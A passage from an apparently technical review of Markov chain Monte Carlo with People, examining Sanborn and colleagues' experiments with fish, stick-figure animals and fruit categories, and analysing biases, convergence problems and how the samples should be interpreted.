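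P(x₁ is the member) = p(x₁|c)g(x₂) / [p(x₁|c)g(x₂) + p(x₂|c)g(x₁)].

If g is the same for both stimuli, it cancels, leaving p(x₁|c)/(p(x₁|c) + p(x₂|c)). A participant who chooses x₁ with this probability follows the ratio rule for the category distribution, as MCMCP requires.

The appendix treats "Which is the better example?" in a similar way. It defines how representative a stimulus is as its probability under the category divided by its average probability under all the other categories. If participants apply the ratio rule to this measure, and the other categories make both stimuli about equally probable, the divisors cancel.

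Both arguments hold only if the alternative distribution, g, is nearly flat between the two stimuli. Sanborn and colleagues consider this reasonable because proposals are usually close to the current stimulus, and a smooth g will hardly differ between them. This justifies the assumption for a single choice but not for the whole chain. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by g(x₁)g(x₂) shows that the participant is following the ratio rule with strength p(x|c)/g(x). By detailed balance, the chain then samples from a distribution proportional to p(x|c)/g(x), however small its steps are. Smaller steps reduce the error in each choice, but the chain needs more of them to cross the category, and the errors accumulate.

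An example worked out for this purpose, and not taken from the paper, shows the size of the effect. Let the category be a bell curve with its centre at 1 and a variance of 1, and let the alternative have its centre at 0 and a variance of 4. Then, apart from a constant,

log [p(x|c)/g(x)] = −(x − 1)²/2 + x²/8 = −(3/8)(x − 4/3)².

This is a bell curve whose centre and variance are both 4/3. The true centre is 1, so the recovered centre has shifted away from the alternative. The result is a caricature that exaggerates the features distinguishing the category. A single choice would not reveal this, because a participant offered x = 1 and x = 1.1 picks the second on 50.5% of trials, compared with 49.9% if the alternative were flat.

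A narrower alternative distorts the result more. If its variance is also 1, the log strength rises linearly with x, and the chain moves towards larger and larger x until it reaches the edge of the space. Participants who take "Which is the giraffe?" to mean "Which is more like a giraffe than a horse?" could therefore end up choosing giraffes with absurdly long necks. MCMCP would then have the same weakness as the labelling task it was designed to replace. A third wording, "Which stimulus is more likely to have come from the category?", is directly about p(x|c) and avoids the problem if participants take it literally.

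What participants read before the task can also affect the samples. In *How Red Is a Ladybeetle?*, León-Villagrá, Mathiaparanam and colleagues analysed the choices 40 students made between drawings of ladybeetles. Half had read that the beetles' colour warns predators that they are toxic, and the other half had read about the usefulness of antennae. Students who had read about colour produced lighter and larger beetles. Their choices don't show whether the text changed their idea of a ladybeetle or only how they understood the question. Sanborn and colleagues accept that no experiment is free of context, so the samples describe a category as the participant understood it in a particular setting.

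### Memory of earlier trials

A computer running MCMC compares two states without any memory of earlier comparisons. A participant may have grown fond of a stimulus that has stayed on the screen for ten trials, or tired of it. To model this, Sanborn and colleagues suppose that on a share η of trials the participant ignores the category and takes the proposal with a fixed probability β:

a(x*; x) = ηβ + (1 − η) f(x*)/(f(x*) + f(x)).

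If β = 0, the participant keeps the current stimulus on every biased trial. Every acceptance probability is then multiplied by 1 − η, which cancels in the detailed balance equation. The stationary distribution is therefore unchanged, but the chain takes longer to explore it. Sanborn and colleagues confirmed this with a simulation of one million states in which half the trials were biased.

If β = 1, the participant takes the proposal on every biased trial, and this changes the result. Sanborn and colleagues had no formula for this case. In their simulation of a category with two peaks, the peaks stayed roughly in place but widened. Two short calculations that are not in the paper explain why.

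Suppose two stimuli that should have shares of 0.8 and 0.2 are always offered against each other, and η is 0.5. The participant leaves the stronger stimulus with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the weaker one with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. The chain therefore spends 0.9/(0.6 + 0.9), or 60%, of its time on the stronger stimulus and 40% on the weaker.

For small steps, the ratio rule is close to the straight line 1/2 + Λ/4, where Λ is the log ratio of the category's probability at the proposed item to its probability at the current one. If the person accepts the proposal regardless on a fraction η of trials, the probability of accepting a step is (1 + η)/2 + (1 − η)Λ/4. For the reverse step, the last term changes sign. The log of the ratio between these two probabilities is about Λ(1 − η)/(1 + η), so the chain behaves as if the choice exponent γ were (1 − η)/(1 + η). When half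 the trials are biased in this way, the exponent is 1/3 and a bell-shaped category looks about 1.7 times as wide as it is. When one trial in ten is biased, the category looks about 11% too wide. Sanborn and colleagues consider this a minor problem, because an unknown γ already leaves the exact spread undetermined.

By the same calculation, a participant who guesses at random on a share η of trials, so that β = 1/2, has an effective exponent of 1 − η. Many known response habits amount to guessing in MCMCP. In *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks* (2013), people who were free to give either of two responses switched about 60% of the time, and 25 of the 29 participants switched more often than they repeated. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) describes the opposite habit, repetition, as common when people make a series of decisions from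 noisy evidence. An ideal observer would also repeat responses if the right answer tended to persist from one trial to the next. But MCMCP randomises the side on which each stimulus appears, so a habit of repeating or alternating sides favours neither the current stimulus nor the proposal and only flattens the samples.

In the ladybeetle study, León-Villagrá and colleagues excluded six of the initial 58 participants for choosing one side too often and four for alternating too regularly. Such screening can miss milder cases, but someone who guesses on one trial in ten makes a category look only about 5% too wide.

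Random placement doesn't help if a participant is attached to a particular stimulus, but interleaving chains should, especially if they come from different categories. Interleaving also makes it less obvious to participants that their earlier choices carry forward.

Later studies provide indirect evidence about how much memory matters. Harrison and colleagues ran an experiment on emotion in spoken sentences twice, once with single-participant chains and once with chains passed from person to person. The results did not differ materially, but participants adjusted a slider rather than making a binary choice.

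*Uncovering Category Representations with Linked MCMC with people* (León-Villagrá, Otsubo and colleagues, 2020) compared long and short sessions of binary choices about apples, oranges and grapes. In the long sessions, eight people each made 6,003 choices. In the short ones, another 123 people worked for 15 minutes each, continuing the chains where the previous person had stopped. Both produced nearly the same distributions. The main exception was the shape of grapes, which was round in the short sessions, while the distribution from the long sessions had several peaks, some of them at oblong shapes.

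This is some evidence that hours of repetitive choices don't badly distort a category. It is weaker evidence about memory from one trial to the next, because even the short sessions contained about 44 choices per chain. The chains were also far from convergence. A multivariate version of R̂ averaged 1.89 in the long sessions and 1.34 in the short ones, and each chain was equivalent to only about 11 independent samples. A moderate difference between the designs could easily have gone unnoticed.

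### A category that changes during the test

In a pilot version of their first fish experiment, Sanborn and colleagues gave participants all their training at the start, followed by all the choices. They show the three chains of one participant, which converged and then moved up and down together. Chains that sample independently from a fixed category would do this only by chance, so the participant's idea of the category was probably changing, which shifted all three chains. However, Sanborn and colleagues do not rule out chance, and this is a single participant.

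Convergence checks are little help here, because chains that drift together look alike. Suppose a category has a standard deviation of 1 at every moment, but its centre moves steadily from 0 to 2 during the session. The pooled samples have their centre at 1 and a variance of 1.33, and R̂ for long chains is close to 1. An experimenter could detect the drift by comparing the first half of all the chains with the second half, because the averages would be 0.5 and 1.5.

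Drift could even create peaks. A participant who thinks of red apples for the first half of a session and green ones for the second would produce samples with two peaks, though they never regarded both colours as good examples at once. A researcher testing the prototype account would wrongly count those samples as evidence against it.

Birnbaum and Wan propose a model of choices between risky options in which a person's true preferences fluctuate over time and their choices also contain random errors. They developed it to describe sequential effects and other departures from independence. If judgements about categories fluctuate in the same way, some of the apparent noise in a participant's choices is change in the category itself.

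For the main fish experiments, Sanborn and colleagues alternated blocks of 60 training trials with blocks of 60 choices, and they did not see the chains move together again. This remedy works only for categories that the experimenter has taught, because a familiar category such as giraffes has no training set to repeat between blocks. Familiar categories may be stable enough not to need it. But Sanborn and colleagues warn that the test stimuli themselves could shift a fragile category, and that it is much harder to see whether the chains are moving together when there is more than one dimension.

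## Fish categories taught in the laboratory, a test with a known answer

Nobody knows the true distribution of a person's giraffe category, so an experimenter can't tell from samples of giraffes how much it matters when people break the method's assumptions. If the category is taught in the laboratory, the experimenter can compare the samples with the distribution that produced the training examples. Sanborn and colleagues did this twice, using drawings of fish.

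The comparison is limited because the experimenter knows what the participants were shown but not what they learned. If the samples differ from the training distribution, the participants may not have learned the categories accurately, or the sampling may not have recovered what they learned. If the samples match the distribution, both the learning and the sampling probably worked, though errors in the two could have cancelled out.

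### The fish and the training

The fish were figures made of ovals. All were 9.1 cm long, and they differed only in height, which varied in steps of 0.13 cm. Participants learned to tell ocean fish from fish-farm fish. According to the instructions, ocean fish fend for themselves and are equally likely to be any size, while farm fish all get the same food and so are similar in size. The computer sampled the heights of ocean fish from a uniform distribution between about 2.6 and 5.8 cm, and those of farm fish from a Gaussian distribution inside that range.

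On a training trial, the participant saw one fish, said which category it came from and learned whether the answer was correct. The session began with 120 of these trials. Choices then alternated with further training in blocks of 60, so participants would not forget the farm fish. On a choice trial, the participant saw the current stimulus and a proposal and was asked which came from the farm, although neither did.

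After 240 choices, the session ended with 60 labelling trials without feedback, which gave the researchers a separate set of judgements to predict from the samples.

### One farm and three questions

In the first experiment, the farm fish had a mean height of 4.19 cm and a standard deviation of 0.39 cm. One group of participants answered "Which fish came from the fish farm?", a second chose the better example of a fish from the farm, and a third chose the fish more likely to have come from it. In theory, the answers to all three questions produce samples from the same distribution.

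Sanborn and colleagues calculated the mean and standard deviation of each person's 180 samples after burn-in. They then tested whether each group's averages of these figures differed from the training values.

| Question | People in the test | Mean height | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which came from the farm? | 12 | t = 0.41, p = 0.69 | t = −1.46, p = 0.17 |
| Which is the better example? | 12 | t = 0.00, p = 1.00 | t = 0.72, p = 0.48 |
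| Which is more likely to have come from the farm? | 10 | t = −0.95, p = 0.37 | t = −0.22, p = 0.83 |

The paper gives 12 people for every question, but the degrees of freedom of the third pair of tests correspond to 10.

None of the six differences is significant, but this is limited evidence that the recovered values match the training values. With 12 people, an error must be about 0.9 times the standard deviation between participants for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Smaller errors are more likely to go unnoticed. To show that the values are equal for practical purposes, the researchers would have had to say beforehand how large an error they would tolerate, and then show that the data ruled out anything larger.

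The agreement on the mean is weaker evidence still, because 4.19 cm was the middle of the range of ocean fish in the first experiment, the middle of the range of heights the computer could show (0.03 to 8.35 cm), and the average of the three chains' starting points (2.63, 4.20 and 5.75 cm). Participants who had learned nothing and guessed on every trial would therefore also have produced the right mean, averaged over enough people. The evidence that the method worked in this experiment comes from the spread, which guessing would not have reproduced, because chains that wander at random from those starting points have a standard deviation of well over 1 cm.

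Sanborn and colleagues conclude that the results are robust to the form of the question. They compared each group only with the training values, but comparing the groups with each other would probably have supported the same conclusion. The largest difference between groups, in the spreads for the first two questions, gives a t of only about 1.5 if their standard errors were similar.

The design also made agreement between the questions likely. A participant who judges a stimulus against some alternative produces samples proportional to p(x|c)/g(x), where g is the distribution of the alternative (as described in the previous section). Here the alternative was the ocean, and participants had been told that ocean fish were equally likely to be any size, so g was constant and the samples were still proportional to p(x|c).

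If the heights of ocean fish had instead followed a bell curve with a mean of 3.80 cm and a standard deviation of 0.78 cm, participants who compared the two categories would have produced samples with a mean of 4.32 cm and a standard deviation of 0.45 cm. Those who considered only the farm fish would still have produced samples with a mean of 4.19 cm and a standard deviation of 0.39 cm. The three questions might then have produced different results. Natural categories are more like this hypothetical case, since horses are not spread evenly over all possible animal shapes.

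### Four farms

The second experiment, which Sanborn and Griffiths first reported in 2007, avoided the problem with the mean by using means away from the centre of the range, which guessing could not reproduce. All participants answered the first question. The researchers trained four groups on different farms, where the mean height was either 3.66 or 4.72 cm and the standard deviation was either 0.13 or 0.31 cm.

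Participants trained on taller fish produced taller samples (t(38) = 7.36), and the group averages were close to the trained means. The trained mean accounts for about 59% of the variance between participants in the mean of their samples. Participants trained on more variable fish also produced more variable samples, but this effect was much weaker (t(38) = 2.01), with the trained spread accounting for about 10% of the variance in sample spread. The effect on spread was significant in a one-tailed test, which is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction, but it would have narrowly missed significance in a two-tailed test.

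The first of these t values also gives an idea of how accurate the method was for one person. The two trained means were 1.06 cm apart. If the group averages differed by about that much, a t of 7.36 with 20 people in each group implies that individual averages varied around their group's average with a standard deviation of about 0.46 cm. That is larger than the spread within either kind of farm. So a typical participant's samples were centred some distance from the mean of the category they had been taught, and these errors largely cancelled when the researchers averaged over the group. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in what people learned from the same fish. But the experiment is much better evidence that the method recovers a group's average category than that it recovers an individual's.

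### Why the recovered spreads were too wide

In the second experiment, the samples tended to have larger standard deviations than the training fish. Sanborn and colleagues offer two explanations. One is perceptual noise, because small errors in perceiving height would make the farm fish seem to vary more than they did. The other is that participants chose less decisively than the ratio rule predicts, which corresponds to a choice exponent γ below 1.

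A low γ widens every category by the same percentage. Perceptual noise adds a fixed amount of variance, so it widens narrow categories a lot and wide ones only a little. The spread was about right for the farm with a standard deviation of 0.39 cm and too large for the two narrower kinds of farm, so Sanborn and colleagues favour perceptual noise. This is plausible because a single step of 0.13 cm changed the height of a typical farm fish by only 3 or 4%, yet was as large as the standard deviation of the narrowest farms.

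A third explanation, which they do not discuss, is that the data probably still included some samples from when the chains were moving toward the centre of the farm. Like perceptual noise, these samples add a roughly fixed amount of variance, so they fit the same pattern. The burn-in of 20 trials was long enough for most participants' chains to cross, but some must have needed more. The farthest chain started about 2.1 cm from the centre, and the proposals had a standard deviation of only 0.22 cm, so even a participant who always chose the better fish would have needed about 20 trials to cover most of that distance.

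The following table shows the standard deviation each explanation would produce, using illustrative values for the size of each effect.

| Trained standard deviation | γ = 0.7 | Perceptual noise of 0.15 cm | 5 of 180 samples about 0.8 cm off centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 cm | 0.47 cm | 0.42 cm | 0.41 cm |
| 0.31 cm | 0.37 cm | 0.34 cm | 0.33 cm |
| 0.13 cm | 0.16 cm | 0.20 cm | 0.18 cm |

The last two columns are too similar to tell apart using the published results. The difference matters in practice because a longer burn-in would remove the leftover samples, but more trials would not remove perceptual noise, which comes from the participant.

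The table also shows how errors could have cancelled in the first experiment. Perceptual noise of 0.15 cm would have raised the standard deviation from 0.39 to 0.42 cm, and a γ of 1.15 would have brought it back to 0.39. A correct spread therefore doesn't prove that participants followed the ratio rule exactly.

### Predicting the labels

Sanborn and colleagues used the final 60 labelling trials for a different check. For each participant, they modelled the farm as a Gaussian with the mean and standard deviation of that person's samples, and the ocean as the uniform distribution used in training. They predicted that the participant would give each fish the more probable label under these two distributions. The predictions were correct on 69% of trials in the first experiment and 75% in the second, both statistically far above the 50% expected by chance.

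These figures should not be compared with 100%, because the two categories overlap. A farm fish of 4.19 cm is as tall as many ocean fish. If a participant had learned both distributions perfectly and gave each label with the probability that it was correct, the best possible prediction would match their answers on only about 75% of trials in the first experiment and 84% in the second, averaged over the four groups. The actual predictions were six and nine percentage points below these limits. A participant who chose the more probable label more consistently would be easier to predict, so the shortfall would be larger.

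Labels are also a poor test of the estimated spread, the part of the result most in doubt, because an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two can still predict them well. If the true standard deviation is 0.13 cm and the samples suggest 0.26 cm, the predictions for the participant just described drop only from about 89% to 85%.

### Who was left out

The results of the second experiment come from 40 of its 50 participants. The researchers excluded the eight whose chains did not cross, one whose chains reached the edge of the range of heights, and one who did not finish. Of the 49 who completed the session, nine (18%) failed a check on their chains, in a task with one dimension and regular reminders of the right answer.

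The crossing rule doesn't use the trained values, so the researchers did not select participants for correct answers. Applying it still makes the recovery of the means and standard deviations look better, because a participant whose three chains stay near their starting points produces samples with a mean of about 4.2 cm and a standard deviation of about 1.3 cm, whichever farm they learned about. The difference between the trained means is large enough that it would almost certainly still show if the eight excluded participants were included. The difference between the spreads might not, because it is barely significant among the other 40 and a few standard deviations near 1.3 cm could obscure it.

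Excluding people whose chains did not converge is still reasonable, since those chains can't be treated as samples from the person's category. An experimenter can apply the same rule to a natural category. But the positive result holds only for people whose chains converge, and there may be fewer such people for other categories.

### One dimension and one peak

With a single dimension, chains that start below or above the category can reach it by moving in one direction. With a single peak, they can't get stuck on a lesser one. Neither experiment included a farm that bred, say, one small and one large variety, with few fish in between. Such a category would have tested whether the method can recover two peaks that are known to exist, which it must do if researchers are to use it to decide between prototypes and exemplars.

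*Look-Ahead Monte Carlo with People* (Blundell, Sanborn and Griffiths, 2012) describes a later test with a known answer in two dimensions. People recruited online studied 24 rectangles, six of which had a height 1.618 times their width, the golden ratio. Six of the other 18 were the same rectangles turned on their sides. Participants then chose the rectangle that looked most like a golden one, and the researchers measured how far the samples were from the true ratio. Because a golden rectangle can be any size, the category is a narrow ridge across the space of widths and heights, and most random steps lead off it.

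Blundell and colleagues compared the ordinary procedure with a variant in which participants also chose between short animations. Each animation showed the rectangle changing in one direction, and the computer drew its next proposal along the chosen direction. They report that the variant needed fewer trials and gave more accurate estimates, so the ordinary procedure could be improved even for rectangles, which varied in only one more dimension than the fish.

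However, the researchers kept the rectangles on the screen by cutting off the proposal distribution at the limits of the space, which breaks detailed balance. With the widths they used, a stimulus at the middle of one edge gets only about 50 to 70% of the weight it should have relative to one in the centre. This distorts the rectangles' sizes more directly than their proportions, which the researchers used to score the samples.

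## Animals and fruit, categories people already have

When Sanborn and colleagues moved from fish farms to natural categories, they no longer had a known answer to compare the samples with, so they relied on indirect checks. These included whether other people preferred the results and whether the samples predicted the same participants' answers in a different task.

### Stick-figure animals

The animals were three-dimensional stick figures that Olman and Kersten (2004) devised in *Classification objects, ideal observers & generative models* to extend classification images from pixels to the shapes of objects. Each figure has nine parameters, including the length and angle of the neck, head and tail, and the spread of the feet. In the experiment, the two figures on the screen rotated once every six seconds so that no single viewpoint could bias the choice.

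Eight people took part, each for five to seven and a half hours. They spent one session on each of four animals (giraffe, horse, cat and dog), answering questions such as "Which animal is the giraffe?" Each session had 999 choices, divided among three chains. Counting automatic rejections, each chain had about 518 samples on average, of which the first 250 were burn-in. In a fifth session, participants labelled each of 1,000 single figures as one of the four animals.

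The averages of the remaining samples tended to look like the right animals. When the samples were pooled over participants, giraffes stood out by the length and angle of their necks, and horses generally had the longest heads. Cats had the longest tails, shortest heads and narrowest stance, while dogs differed somewhat from the others in the length and angle of the head.

Categories can seem to overlap more than they do when features are examined one at a time, because two animals may share a range of neck lengths and a range of leg lengths but combine them differently. Sanborn and colleagues therefore fitted a nine-dimensional Gaussian to each participant's samples of each animal. They then counted how many samples of every animal fell inside the region that should contain 95% of that Gaussian's probability.

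| Region | Giraffe samples inside | Horse samples inside | Cat samples inside | Dog samples inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giraffe | 95.4% | 4.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Horse | 9.7% | 96.0% | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| Cat | 0.0% | 4.4% | 93.6% | 14.3% |
| Dog | 2.1% | 4.4% | 3.7% | 95.4% |

The cat region contains 14.3% of the dogs, but the dog region contains only 3.7% of the cats. Differences in size probably explain part of this, because a broad category covers a larger share of a narrow one than the reverse. The researchers estimated that cats filled about one and a half times as much of the space as dogs, and horses about one and a half times as much as giraffes. The share of giraffes in the horse region is likewise twice the share of horses in the giraffe region.

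The exact percentages are less reliable than they look in the table. A nine-dimensional Gaussian has 54 parameters (nine averages, nine variances and 36 covariances), and the researchers estimated them from about 800 samples per animal, each closely related to the one before. In the later fruit experiment by León-Villagrá and colleagues, a whole chain was equivalent to only about 11 independent samples. If the animal chains were similar, three of them provided about 33 independent samples for estimating 54 parameters.

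### How little of the space the animals filled

To measure the size of a category, Sanborn and colleagues took the convex hull of a participant's samples, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all, and divided its volume by that of the whole space. The average was 0.004% for giraffes, 0.006% for horses, 0.003% for cats and 0.002% for dogs. From these percentages, they concluded that typicality ratings of random figures would have been mostly uninformative.

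An experimenter could make any category look tiny by choosing a needlessly large space. Sanborn and colleagues checked for this by finding the smallest box that held every sample across all participants and animals. This box filled 99% of the space. The check is lenient because the single most extreme sample in each direction determines the box's size.

The hulls are probably smaller than the categories, since a limited number of samples rarely reaches a category's outer edge. In nine dimensions, a hull that is 20% too narrow in every direction has only 13% of the correct volume. But even if the categories were a hundred times larger than the hulls, their members would still be rare among random figures. A thousand figures would include only two to six each of giraffes, horses, cats and dogs.

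For their labelling session, Sanborn and colleagues used the same space of figures as Olman and Kersten. It was much smaller than the space they used for the choices, and a higher proportion of its figures looked like animals. In pilot tests, however, the chains often ran into its edges, so the researchers made the space for the choices about two and a half times wider per feature, or about 3,800 times larger overall. Only 0.4% of the samples then fell inside the old range, and the researchers conclude that the true categories lie outside it.

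The 0.4% is weaker evidence for this than it seems, again because there are nine dimensions. If the features varied independently and 54% of samples were inside the old range on each one, only 0.54⁹, or 0.4%, would be inside on all nine. A category centred within the old range could therefore still produce this figure. The pilot chains that pressed against the edges are better evidence that the range was too small.

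### Which average animal other people preferred

Eighty new people chose which of two average figures better represented each animal. One was the average of all the samples from the chains, and the other was the average of all the figures that participants had labeled as that animal. Most raters chose the average from the chains for giraffes (99%), horses (73%) and dogs (69%), but only 25% chose it for cats.

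With 80 raters, these results are unlikely to be due to chance, including the one for cats. Sanborn and colleagues do not explain why the cat failed, but the average of the samples may not have been a typical sample. The researchers noticed hints of more than one peak in the tail angles of several animals. If some of the sampled cats held their tails up and others held them down, the average cat would have a tail that sticks straight out. Averaging over eight people with different ideas of a cat could have the same effect. Showing raters individual samples would have avoided this problem.

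The comparison also changes both the task and the range of figures. An average of figures from the old range must lie inside that range, whereas the chains could leave it. If the old range excluded long necks, the labelling task could not have produced a good giraffe. As explained earlier, labels don't determine the centre of a category even when the range is wide, but the ratings don't show how much of the giraffe's advantage came from the method and how much from the wider range. A high score could also reflect a shared taste for caricature, if raters and participants both judged giraffes by how much they differed from horses.

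### Why the samples predicted labels poorly

If the samples describe a participant's four categories correctly, they should predict how that participant labels a new figure. Sanborn and colleagues predicted that the participant would choose the animal whose fitted Gaussian gave the figure the highest probability. They were right on 32% of trials, compared with 25% for random guessing. The difference is highly significant (z = 14.5), mainly because there were 8,000 trials.

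Their explanation is that the labelled figures came from a small region where the chains had left few samples. The sample counts support this, since the chains produced roughly 25,000 samples after burn-in, and 0.4% of that is about 100, or three per participant for each animal. The predictions therefore depended on the outer tails of the fitted Gaussians, where small errors in the fit can change the estimated probability a lot. At three standard deviations from the centre of a one-dimensional Gaussian, overestimating the standard deviation by 20% more than triples the estimated probability. Such errors in nine dimensions and four categories could easily put the wrong animal first. The fish experiments also fit the explanation, because the labelled fish covered the same range as the category and the predictions came close to the best possible score.

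Sanborn and colleagues tried two variations, one in which participants match probabilities and one that replaces the fitted Gaussian with a small hump on every sample. Both gave very similar results. This makes it less likely that the decision rule or the Gaussian shape caused the problem, but every version extrapolated from the same distant samples.

The explanation is plausible. If it is right, predictions should be better for labelled figures that lie closer to the samples, and much better if participants label figures taken from the chains, but Sanborn and colleagues report neither comparison. The 25% baseline is also easy to beat, because always predicting a participant's most common label would be right at least 25% of the time, and more often if the participant favoured one animal. For someone who called a third of the figures dogs, this rule would predict labels better than the samples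 would. A fair judgement would also need an upper limit on accuracy, which the researchers could have measured by showing some figures twice and seeing how often people repeated their labels.

### Fruit and the case against a single prototype

The next experiment used apples, oranges and grapes to show how samples could test the prototype account. Under that account, a category has one central example, and a stimulus is a worse example the farther it is from that center. Suppose red, brown and green apples lie in that order along a line. Any prototype on the line is closer to brown than to at least one of the other two colors, so red and green can't both be better examples than brown. A participant whose samples cluster at red and green, with a gap at brown, therefore can't be using a single prototype of this kind.

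Six numbers described each fruit. Three set the size and arrangement of three circles, whose joint outline formed the shape, and three set the colour. The fruit appeared on a plate, which participants were to imagine was ten inches across, so that size could distinguish a grape from an apple. Eight people made 2,001 choices for each fruit, in three chains of 667. The computer randomly mixed trials from all nine chains, and on each trial participants picked the better example of the named fruit.

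### Between in numbers and between in the mind

The argument about red, brown and green requires brown to lie between the other two, which depends on how the stimuli are arranged. Distance in the parameter space is the difference between the numbers the computer uses to draw two fruits, while distance in a psychological space reflects how different the fruits look to the participant. Prototype and exemplar models are theories about psychological space, so Sanborn and colleagues wanted to look for peaks there.

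Plotting hue on a straight scale can make one category look like two. Designers often give hue as an angle from 0° to 360°, with red at both ends. If a participant has one prototype, a pure red, the samples fall near 5° and near 355°. On a straight scale they form two peaks with green and blue between them, even though the participant sees the two reds as similar.

The usual way to build a psychological space is multidimensional scaling, which arranges stimuli so that those judged similar end up close together. In its classical form, it needs a similarity judgement for every pair. With 4,650 samples for one fruit, the average in this experiment, that would be nearly 11 million judgements. Sanborn and colleagues instead showed each participant 90 fruits and asked, for every one of them, which five of the others were its nearest neighbours. They then trained a small neural network to turn the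 six numbers of any fruit into a position in the new space, using a method called DrLIM. For two fruits at distance D, the network's error was

D²/2 if the participant had called them neighbours, and
(0.3 − D)²/2 if not, unless D exceeded 0.3, when it was zero.

Training pulls neighbours together and pushes other fruits away from each other until they are 0.3 apart. Because the network takes a fruit's numbers as input, it can also place fruits that nobody compared, including all the samples from the chains.

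Most participants' spaces grouped the fruits mainly by colour, though shape also had an effect. One participant's space depended most on shape, and size seemed to matter more than colour. The error fell more slowly beyond about three dimensions, but Sanborn and colleagues used two to keep the presentation simple.

The choice of fruits may have encouraged the colour groups. The 90 stimuli combined nine distinct colours with five shapes and two sizes, so every fruit had nine others of exactly the same colour. A participant could choose all five neighbours from these nine, and the network, which was trained on no judgements about the shades in between, would then learn to cluster the fruits by colour.

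Converting samples from the computer's scale to psychological space can also distort a category. Suppose a row of colours runs from green to red in three equal stretches of the computer's scale. The green and red stretches each cover 0.2 units of psychological space, because the shades within them look alike, while the middle stretch covers 1 unit. If a participant finds all the colours equally good examples of the category, the chain spends a third of its time in each stretch. In psychological space, the samples are then five times as dense at the ends as in the middle, so a category with no peaks appears to have two. Researchers can correct for this by placing stimuli spaced evenly on the computer's scale into the same psychological space and dividing the density of the samples by the density of these stimuli.

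Later work with the same scaling method suggests that the space also depends on how researchers ask about similarity. In *Uncovering children's concepts and conceptual change*, by León-Villagrá, Ehrlich and colleagues (2022), 30 adults and 60 children sorted the same type of artificial fruit into boxes by kind. The adults' space was organised mainly by shape. When asked to explain their groups, they named shape 59 times and colour 34 times, while children of four and five more often named colour. The adults in the earlier experiment relied mostly on colour, but they chose neighbours instead of sorting by kind, and they saw a different set of fruits. If the arrangement of the fruits changes this much, the number of peaks may change too. Sanborn and colleagues say that strong claims would require a space that stays much the same under different reasonable assumptions.

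### When unfinished chains look like separate peaks

The fruit chains seldom moved, with acceptance rates of only 2.5% to 15%. Each had about 775 samples left after burn-in. If the rates include automatic rejections, a chain moved about 19 times in that period at the lowest rate and about 116 times at the highest, and the rest of its samples were repeats.

The published plots show one participant's chains. The samples fell into separate clusters, and at least two of the three chains seemed to have visited each cluster. These clusters may not mean that the category has several peaks. When the researchers simulated sampling from a category with only one peak, three chains that had not converged could produce a similar number of clusters. A slow chain stays in one part of the category for a long time, then jumps to another part and stays there. With so few jumps, the gaps between the places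 where it stays can be due to chance.

Poor mixing can also hide real peaks. If all three chains settle among red apples and none reaches the green ones, the samples have a single peak and seem to fit a prototype. The experiment therefore couldn't settle the question either way, and Sanborn and colleagues present it as a demonstration of how to test it. They counted clusters only by eye. They suggest that, with better samples, researchers could fit models with different numbers of clusters and choose between them using a criterion that penalises unnecessary clusters.

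### Getting a chain across the gap

A chain that moves in short steps can travel from red apples to green ones only if the participant accepts some poor examples of apples on the way. Sanborn and colleagues mixed in long jumps to avoid this. These made up one in five proposals, and half changed only the colour while the other half changed only the shape. Participants are more likely to accept a jump that changes one aspect at a time, since they will reject a green apple that is also the wrong shape.

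Even so, most jumps fail. If good green apples take up 1% of the colour space, one proposal in a thousand is a jump from a red apple to a good green one. A chain of 1,550 samples would include one or two such proposals, and a participant who likes both colours equally would accept half of them, so many chains would never move from red to green. More frequent jumps would help, but more of the participant's choices would then involve obviously bad fruit.

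Tempering, which varies the choice exponent, makes the gap easier to cross. Suppose red and green apples have strength 1 and the brown ones between them have strength 0.01. A participant with a choice exponent of 1 prefers a brown apple to a red one on 1% of trials, while one with an exponent of 1/2 does so on 9%. A version of tempering called Metropolis-coupled MCMC runs a chain with a low exponent, which moves between red and green more easily, alongside a chain with a high exponent. The chains occasionally swap their current stimuli, so the high-exponent chain also moves between red and green.

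On a computer, the program calculates whether to accept an exchange from the known strengths. Experimenters don't know these for a person, but a calculation that is not in the paper shows that the participant could decide this too. Let the strict chain have exponent γ₁ and current stimulus x₁, and the loose chain exponent γ₂ and current stimulus x₂. Applied to the pair of chains together, the Barker acceptance rule gives the exchange the probability

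f(x₂)^(γ₁ − γ₂) / [f(x₂)^(γ₁ − γ₂) + f(x₁)^(γ₁ − γ₂)].

This is the ratio rule for choosing x₂ over x₁, with an exponent equal to the strict exponent minus the loose one. If the strict exponent is twice the loose one, the difference equals the loose exponent. The experimenter could then show both stimuli under the loose conditions, ask which is the better apple, and make the exchange if the participant picks x₂. How to halve a person's exponent reliably is still unsolved.

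### Linking people into one chain

In their 2020 study, León-Villagrá and colleagues tried to shorten the sessions. They repeated the fruit experiment with slightly changed ranges of size and lightness. In the linked version, about 15 people, one after another, shared the 6,003 choices that one person made in the long version. The researchers collected eight complete sets of choices for each version.

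The linked chains agreed with one another better, as described earlier, but they did not supply clearly more information.

| Fruit | Acceptance rate, long sessions | Acceptance rate, linked | Independent samples, long sessions | Independent samples, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 9% | 13% | 185 | 166 |
| Orange | 10% | 10% | 211 | 249 |
| Grape | 15% | 17% | 179 | 206 |

The acceptance rates include automatic rejections. The counts of independent samples are totals for all eight sets, which contained about 18,000 to 23,000 recorded samples per fruit, so roughly a hundred recorded samples were equivalent to one independent sample. Both versions used the same mixture of steps and jumps as Sanborn and colleagues, and passing a chain to a new person does not make a jump more likely to land on a good green apple. Linking can free a chain that is stuck because one participant keeps preferring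 the same fruit.

Linking also helps to interpret the distribution of grape shapes, which had several peaks in the long sessions but only one in the linked chains. If some people thought of grapes as oblong and others as round, the linked chains should have found both shapes, since they passed through many more people. The extra peaks in the long sessions therefore probably came from slow chains, as simulations by Sanborn and colleagues had shown could happen. Alternatively, people with different ideas of a grape's shape may have pulled each linked chain towards a compromise.

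In a second experiment, 40 new people each rated 192 fruits taken from the chains for how much they resembled an apple, an orange and a grape. Fruits scored highest on their own category, and it made almost no difference whether they came from long or linked chains. Because people rated individual samples, this check avoids the problem with averaging that may have distorted the result for the cat. But it tests only whether the sampled fruits are good members of their category. A chain that produced only red apples would still pass, because ratings of individual fruits don't measure whether green apples are missing.

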